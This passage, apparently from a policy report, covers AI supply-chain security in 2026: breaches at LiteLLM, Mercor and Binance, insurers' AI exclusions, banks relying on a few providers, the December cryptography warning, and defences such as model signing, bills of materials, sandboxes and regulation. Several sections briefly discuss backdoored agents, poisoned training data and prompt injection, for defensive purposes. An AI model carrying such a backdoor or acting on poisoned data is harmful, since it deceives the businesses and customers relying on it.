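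The survey asked people about their intentions soon after the news broke, without making them choose between actual products. Companies that list security among their main worries about AI are also not choosing between products when they answer, so their answers poorly predict what they will buy.

### The use of AI in 2026

American employees' use of AI at work grew despite the theft of credentials through LiteLLM, the breach at Mercor and the spread of Miasma. Gallup found that 53% used it at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from 45% a year earlier, and that daily use rose from 10% to 16%. The Binance theft came too late to affect these figures. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, a quarter of American businesses used AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Programmers are the people most likely to have heard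 of LiteLLM and Miasma, but their industry is still among the heaviest users of AI.

Rising use shows that people are not generally abandoning AI, but security failures may still have slowed its growth. For example, if daily use would have reached 19% without these failures, they reduced it by three percentage points, but the published figure would still be 16%.

Companies may also use AI more often but keep it away from sensitive work. Samsung restricted its employees' use of chatbots in 2023 after some of them put confidential source code into ChatGPT. It then announced its own model for internal use, so its distrust of outside chatbots did not lead it to give up AI. An employee who uses AI to tidy up e-mails and one who lets it approve insurance claims would count the same under Gallup's question. The claims work might be worth far more to the employer, and caution about security is most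 likely to affect that kind of use.

Companies may also limit their spending on AI for reasons other than security. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. Most of the others therefore had a financial reason not to spend more on AI, even if they believed it was perfectly safe.

### Security compared with other reasons for holding back

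Surveys that ask about several obstacles to using AI are more useful than those that ask only about security. When the Census Bureau asked American businesses in the winter of 2023–24 why they did not plan to use AI, by far the most common answer was that it did not apply to their work. Businesses that have no use for AI have no need to consider whether it is secure.

Financial companies answered differently in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. They named the safety, security and robustness of models as the largest constraint on their use of AI apart from regulation, ahead of a shortage of skilled staff. Three-quarters of them were already using AI. The two surveys are compatible, because security becomes important once a company has found a use for AI and must decide how far to rely on it. However, "safety, security and robustness"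 covers a model's ordinary errors as well as attacks.

An experiment could separate these reasons better. Researchers could show half of a group of purchasing managers a report of a real breach, then offer the whole group imaginary AI products that differ in price, accuracy and security. If the managers who read the report would pay 10% more for a more secure product and the others only 4% more, reading the report would have raised the premium for security by about six percentage points. If the managers who read the report were also more likely to reject every product, that would be evidence that a breach at one supplier puts people off AI in general.

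### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a financial reason to judge AI's risks carefully, and some have been trying to avoid covering them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims involving almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

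Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when a model performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model before insuring it. The policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at the start but only 85% later. A fall in accuracy is easier to insure than a secret backdoor because the insurer can measure it.

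Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands of claims with the same cause. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay out between $80 million and $120 million a year and can set its prices accordingly. If all the customers rely on one model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone at once, the average payout is still $100 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails, which could bankrupt it.

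An insurer may exclude AI from its policies only because it has few past claims to learn from and cannot tell how many customers depend on the same model, not because it thinks AI is especially likely to fail. Exclusions could still slow the use of AI, since a hospital might trust a model but be unwilling to use it without insurance. Insurance also would not usually make up for lost trust. According to Insurance Business, cyber policies can cover data breaches and interruptions to business, but generally not damage to a company's reputation.

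### Many banks relying on the same few models

Financial supervisors have a similar worry about shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned in November 2024 that reliance on a few AI providers could make the financial system more fragile. In the British survey, the three most commonly named providers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that companies reported, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers.

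A shared model could cause losses even without an attack. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said a weakness common to widely used models might lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. If twenty banks' models all underestimated the danger of commercial property loans, the banks would all lend too much and then take losses together. Trading models that react to bad news in the same way could also deepen a fall in prices. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

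After a breach at a small AI supplier, cautious banks might all move to the two or three providers with the best reputations. Each bank could be safer, but the next failure at one of those providers would affect more banks at once. Placing too much trust in a few suppliers could therefore endanger the financial system as much as a lack of trust in AI.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

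On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued with seven other technology companies, supported the advice. The Bank of England told lenders the same day to make the change as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

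*Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told his followers on X that evening to assume that the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography. Bitcoin uses elliptic curve cryptography to check that whoever spends a coin is its owner. Anyone who could work out an owner's private key from the public key could take that owner's coins.

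| Date | What happened | Bitcoin's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The day before the warnings | Peaks at $61,243 |
| 2–3 December | The official warning and Prince's posts | Falls from about $59,300 to $50,900 |
| 4 December, evening in New York | Heavy selling | Drops about 10% in half an hour |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI explain what they found | Rises to $44,600 from a low of about $41,400 |

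The last row comes from 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on reporting by the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk. It adds that nobody has published evidence that AI has broken bitcoin's cryptography. A warning cut the price by almost a third in four days, without any known attack.

Most of the fall came before the two AI companies' announcement, when investors knew that something was wrong but not what it was. In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They also brought forward their switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. After the statement, the price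 recovered about a sixth of its loss.

Borrowing made the fall in cryptocurrency prices worse. Many investors buy with borrowed money, and when prices drop, lenders make them sell, which pushes prices down further. Berkowitz (2026), in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, reports that more than 500,000 traders had to sell in this way. The whole market lost over $420 billion in a week, and that loss reflects these forced sales as well as traders' fear about cryptography.

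Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, links the panic to a fall of more than 40% in bitcoin's price since 4 September. But the warnings cannot explain the whole decline, because bitcoin had already dropped from just under $79,000 on the night of the Binance theft to about $61,000 before them.

An event study can also understate an event's effect, because the method works only if the event has little effect on the benchmark. Bitcoin fell about 25% that week, while an index of 20 leading cryptocurrencies fell 22%. Measured against that index, bitcoin's abnormal return would be only about −3%, because the same news had lowered the whole index, which includes bitcoin.

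Investors also moved money towards companies that might profit from the problem. Before the stock market opened on 3 December, shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were up 11% and 10%, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026). Shares in the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were down 14%. American shares as a whole fell only slightly (Choe, 2026, *Bitcoin drops toward $53,000, and U.S. stocks slip*), although banks and shops also depend on cryptography. Banks and shops can replace the cryptography on their own systems, whereas bitcoin has no central owner who can order a change.

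These price movements are evidence of distrust of bitcoin's cryptography, not of AI. The AI had worked well enough to find weaknesses that people had missed, and a company might respond by buying more AI to look for flaws in its own systems.

The warning could still damage trust in the people who issue warnings. Sabin compares it with an alarm in October about flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Those flaws proved much harder to exploit than people first feared. After several such scares, companies may respond more slowly to a warning about an AI supplier, even when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

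## Proposed defences, tested against the cases

Investors and customers rarely punish a breach for long, so AI suppliers may need other reasons to improve their security. Engineers and governments have proposed ways to prove where a component came from, limit what an attacker can do with it, and make suppliers legally responsible for protecting it. Most of these defences would have helped in at least one of the earlier cases, but none would have helped in all of them.

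### Signing and checking one model

A language model usually comes as several files that contain the weights (often split into parts), settings and a chat template. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing these files together. The developer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with its private key.

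Suppose the insurer from the earlier example downloads such a model to sort claims. It uses the developer's public key to check the signature on the manifest. Then it computes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the list (shortened here):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the insurer computes | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
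| Weights, part 2 | 04ba… | 04ba… | Yes |
| Chat template | e93f… | 51d8… | No |

The weights are intact, but somebody changed the chat template after the developer signed the manifest, so the insurer should reject the whole model. The attacker could not have hidden the change by editing the manifest too, because that would have invalidated the signature, and making a new one requires the developer's private key.

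If the developer had trained the model on poisoned data, every line would still match. The signature proves who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it isn't evidence that the model is harmless. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. It also claims that signing makes developers immune to accusations of negligence, which is hard to believe, because a valid signature on a poisoned model would help a customer prove who had released it.

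The signer may not be the company that trained the model. Nvidia signs the models it publishes on its hub, NGC, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature proves that Nvidia released that copy, but the customer still has to trust Nvidia to have obtained the right model from Meta.

Checking a signature is quick. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second can compute the hashes for the 131-gigabyte Llama copy in a little over two minutes. The customer needs a reliable copy of the signer's public key. In NVIDIA's instructions, the key comes from the same online service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace both. A customer can reduce this risk by keeping the key from an earlier download.

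Developers have the harder job of protecting the private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to avoid keeping one for long. The training system proves its identity to Sigstore, a free signing service, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so the developer can spot releases it did not authorise, as website owners do with Certificate Transparency.

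Developers have started to adopt model signing. Nvidia has signed all its own models on NGC since March 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common signing format that June. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, has built a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model hub.

The two attacks on LiteLLM showed that signature checks can stop an attacker who has stolen only an upload token, but not one who controls the release system. CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again when it is published. A difference between the two signed manifests could reveal that an insider altered the model in between, unless that insider controlled both signatures.

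### Provenance records and bills of materials

A developer can also sign a record of how it made a model and what it used, or a statement about the model's properties, such as its score on a test. The insurer could then use software to reject any model without a signed record of its training data.

Such a record is only as reliable as its signer. CoSAI proposes that customers stop trusting anyone who signs a false statement. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar after its false certificates were discovered, but a false statement about training data might go undetected for years. A true record can also mislead, as Miasma's valid provenance records did.

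A bill of materials lists a product's components. In the earlier example of an Ohio firm that retrained a Qwen model and sold it to the insurer, the list might include:

| Component | Supplier | What the list records |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Alibaba | The Qwen version and the hash of its weights |
| Further training data | The Ohio firm | 80,000 insurance claims from 2025 |
| Program that runs the model | The vLLM project | The exact version |
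| Gateway | LiteLLM | The exact version |

If researchers found a backdoor in that version of Qwen, the insurer could search its lists and find the affected product the same day. The two main formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

A complete list is harder to produce. In the AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined, a list of direct dependencies would cover at most 41% of the packages. It could easily omit LiteLLM, which other programs install automatically. The supplier also has to update the list with every release, and some developers will not want competitors or copyright lawyers to see what they trained their models on. With a complete list, a company would have known within minutes in March whether it might have installed the harmful LiteLLM, but the list would not have prevented the theft of its credentials.

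Atlantic Council (2025), a report from the American think tank, recommends "know your supplier" checks on whether other organisations in the chain follow good security practices. Meta could have asked Mercor how it protected its data. But to find the weakness that mattered, Meta would have had to trace the chain from Mercor to LiteLLM and then to the scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline.

### Narrower access and shorter-lived credentials

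Under a rule called least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its job requires. Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) lists this first among ten principles for managing AI agents, followed by a traceable identity for each agent.

Least privilege could have limited the theft through Drift, Salesloft's chatbot. A token that could add sales contacts but not read old support messages would have been far less useful to the thieves. Restricting access to approved network addresses also helped Okta, although thieves inside Drift's own cloud systems might have got around it. The main drawback of such limits is the staff time needed to work out what access each tool needs and adjust its permissions when the work changes.

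Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them. A token stolen at a random point in its life will work for half its lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year token and thirty minutes for a one-hour token. LiteLLM accidentally published a master key in May 2026. A 90-day limit would have disabled that key more than six weeks before an attacker used it.

Malware can do a lot of damage in thirty minutes, however, and an attacker who stays on a computer can take each new token as it arrives. The Binance attackers took over two engineers' computers nine days before the theft, so shorter-lived tokens alone might not have stopped them. Programs also need a reliable way to renew their credentials, and a fault in the renewal service can stop everything that relies on it.

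### Isolation, delayed updates and fallback suppliers

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a sandbox that allowed connections only to approved sites would have stopped the backdoored agents from downloading the attacker's program, but the list of sites would have to be short. TeamPCP's malware, for example, could leave stolen data on GitHub, which many programmers' tools need to reach. A sandbox also would not stop a backdoored agent from approving a false insurance claim if its job was to approve claims.

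The American military is adopting the approach. The 2026 defence law orders a Pentagon task force to develop AI sandboxes and write common requirements for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Delaying an update works when other people discover the problem quickly, as they did with LiteLLM but not with SolarWinds. It also depends on others installing the update first. If every customer waited a day, some attacks would take longer to discover, although security companies would still scan new releases.

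Long delays in installing updates leave known flaws unpatched, as happened to some of NotPetya's victims. A company could delay routine updates for a day or two and install urgent security fixes at once, but an attacker who controlled a supplier could label a harmful release urgent.

Fallback suppliers keep a service running when the main supplier fails, much as copies in other regions did for AWS customers after the Gulf strikes. If the insurer would lose $100,000 for each day without its model and expects two such days a year, a fallback is worth up to about $200,000 a year. That amount has to cover regular tests of the second model on real claims. A fallback doesn't prevent the theft of secrets, and can make it easier because a second company holds the insurer's data.

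### Four recommendations for governments and companies

The Council on Foreign Relations article that sets out the four-step argument combines several of these defences. It recommends that governments and companies treat all AI-written code as untrusted and review it before use. The article cites an analysis by the security company Veracode, which found exploitable flaws in nearly 45% of AI-generated code. A good review would probably have caught many of the flaws in the programs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for CrowdStrike, but it would not have caught the SolarWinds attack, which left the source code unchanged. Review also takes up some of the time that AI saves.

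Another recommendation is a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request, even those from inside the company. For AI, the article proposes sandboxes, least privilege and constant monitoring for unusual behaviour. The access limits suit the Drift and Binance cases well. The monitoring is less convincing, because the article also argues that a compromised agent's behaviour is indistinguishable from legitimate activity. Monitoring might still catch an agent that suddenly copied a million customer records.

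The article also recommends that organisations eliminate "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without permission) by approving tools centrally and keeping records of their use. If Binance's Engineer A had been able to install coding tools only from an approved list, the tampered installer would not have reached the engineer's computer. But the fake job assignment that deceived Engineer B was not an AI tool, and many victims of the LiteLLM attacks had chosen LiteLLM as a legitimate product.

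The remaining recommendation is that national security and critical infrastructure operators continuously check that nobody has altered their models, and practise responding to AI incidents on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Comparing hashes would reveal an altered file but not a backdoor introduced during training. Practice is cheaper and would help with almost any attack. In the Binance theft, for example, staff had to improvise a way to cut off the thieves.

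The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that the American government encourage suppliers to meet common standards by buying AI only from those that comply.

### What binds whom in December 2026

Most of the American measures bind government departments or depend on companies' consent. The European Union has begun to impose legal duties on suppliers.

| Measure | Whom it binds | From when |
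|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile and control overlays | No private company | Still in draft in August 2026 |
| US defence law, section 1512 | The Defense Department | Policy due 16 June 2026, report due 31 August 2026 |
| US defence law, section 1513 | The Defense Department, then its AI contractors | Progress report due 16 June 2026; no date for contractors |
| US defence law, section 6601 | The National Security Agency | Law since 18 December 2025 |
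| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; AI developers only if they volunteer | 2 June 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
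| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly those who supply the systems | Originally 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |

**American standards.** NIST's preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants discussed how to keep the profile stable over time. NIST is also writing control overlays, which select and adapt measures from its catalogue of security controls. The overlays may have more practical effect than the profile, because federal agencies already use the catalogue.

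U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defence secretary 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy that covers model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. A report due in August had to assess the department's use of unauthorised AI and of models from "foreign countries of concern". The law also bans certain suppliers.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) could eventually affect companies more. It orders the Pentagon to write a security framework and apply it to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the department's AI. The framework covers weights, source code, training data and methods. Like RAND's security levels, it matches protection to the likely attacker. The most capable models need protection similar to that of national security systems.

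Contractors may wait a long time for the details. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contractors' duties. The Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors began with the 2020 defence law and became final only in autumn 2025, when many contractors were still unprepared. The new duties also might not reach a supplier such as Mercor or LiteLLM unless it had a defence contract or a contractor passed the requirements on.

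Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by other states, but companies do not have to follow that guidance. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes separate advice that the agency issued jointly on the AI supply chain. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors and further voluntary guidance, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

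**Executive Order 14409.** The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

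The agencies finished the review framework by 1 August, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether it would publish it. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, asked the president in a September coalition letter to make it public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days proves too short. It adds that the sensitive model details the government collects could attract attackers. The reviews focus on what a model can do to other people's computers, so they might not reveal that its training data was poisoned.

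Besides relying on cooperation, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the same analysis.

**The White House accord.** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

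The companies later agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The controls focus on dangerous capabilities and on models that enter other systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor could approve them without examining suppliers such as Mercor.

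Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. From December 2027, manufacturers must also build their products securely, supply security updates and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies. The law mostly exempts free software that nobody sells, and it often won't cover AI services that customers use only over the internet.

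The AI Act covers some of what the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The act sets separate security requirements for high-risk systems, including protection against data poisoning. These would apply to a model that sets prices for health insurance but usually not to a chatbot that answers staff questions about claims. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest.

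### The dispute over compulsory security

The economic case for compulsory rules is that suppliers spend too little on security because other people bear much of the loss from a breach. Suppose better access controls would cost a chatbot supplier $3 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a serious breach from 6% to 2%. A breach would cost the supplier $50 million and its customers $200 million.

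Supplier's expected saving: 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million

Everyone's expected saving: 0.04 × $250 million = $10 million

The controls are well worth buying, but the supplier would lose $1 million a year by paying for them. Customers could demand compensation in their contracts, giving the supplier a reason to spend more. But hundreds of small customers may lack the bargaining power to do so, and a supplier that goes bankrupt, as DigiNotar did, may be unable to pay. GCSCC (2026), a cybersecurity centre at the University of Oxford, argues that a more resilient AI supply chain will need incentives for secure behaviour as well as technical safeguards.

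The cases support the argument about incentives. NotPetya's victims passed losses on to their customers, and Mercor was negotiating a doubled valuation within months of its breach. The cases are weaker evidence that any particular rule would reduce the losses.

Opponents object to the cost of compliance, which falls most heavily on small companies. A $500,000 assessment would equal 5% of annual revenue for a start-up with $10 million in sales, but 0.0005% for a company with $100 billion. If the rules drove small suppliers out, more customers would depend on the same few large ones. Overlapping rules add to the cost. According to MeriTalk, the 2026 defence law also requires the Pentagon to identify and eliminate duplicate cybersecurity requirements.

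Another objection is that security checks slow the release of new models. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives opposed a longer review for this reason. According to Newsday, Trump had postponed signing the order because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Congress addressed the same concern in section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slower development.

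If American developers held each model back for a 30-day review and Chinese developers did not, an eight-month lead in released models would shrink to about seven months. The loss would stay at about a month rather than grow with each release, because developers could keep working on the next model during the review. Rules that took researchers away from that work, or restricted their access to the weights, could reduce the lead further.

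Rules can also encourage companies to satisfy an auditor without becoming much safer. DigiNotar had passed outside audits under a European standard before the intruder got in through outdated software. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide rule requiring software suppliers to attest that they followed secure practices, arguing that the rule had put compliance ahead of security.

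This objection is strongest against rules that demand something nobody can check. If a law required developers to certify that their models contain no backdoors, the certificates would provide little information, because no available test can establish that a model has none. A duty to report a break-in within 24 hours is much easier to enforce and costs little. If DigiNotar had warned the authorities and browser makers the day after it discovered its intruder, they would have had two weeks to act before the large-scale interception in Iran began.

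Procurement rules fall between mandatory and voluntary standards, since a company can avoid them by not selling to the government. They suit the Pentagon, which can pay more for better security. They help the insurer less, unless suppliers adopt the same protections for all their customers. Crowell & Moring thinks this could happen because the Pentagon buys so much.

### Defences against cases

The table gives a case in which each defence would probably have helped and one in which it would have failed or done little.

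| Defence | Would probably have helped | Would have failed or done little | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | LiteLLM, March 2026: the thieves had only an upload token | LiteLLM, October 2026: the attacker controlled the release system | Protecting the signing key |
| Bills of materials | LiteLLM: victims could have identified affected systems sooner | Poisoned web text: the developer would not know to list it | Keeping the lists complete |
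| Least privilege | Drift: the tokens gave access to old support messages | Crypto AG: the supplier had built in the weakness | Staff time and less convenient tools |
| Short-lived credentials | LiteLLM, October 2026: a published key worked for months | Binance: the attackers controlled engineers' computers | A dependable renewal system |
| Isolated agents | Backdoored agents that download an attacker's program | A backdoored agent that approves false claims | Agents can do less |
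| Waiting a day to update | All three harmful LiteLLM versions | SolarWinds: discovery took about nine months | Later security fixes |
| Fallback suppliers | Gulf strikes: copies elsewhere kept services running | Mercor: the thieves already had the data | Paying for and testing a second system |
| Reporting within 24 hours | DigiNotar: it hid the break-in for weeks | SolarWinds: the company did not know for months | Staff time during an emergency |
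| Outside audits | LiteLLM, October 2026: an auditor might have found the published key | DigiNotar: it had passed its audits | Fees, which weigh most on small firms |
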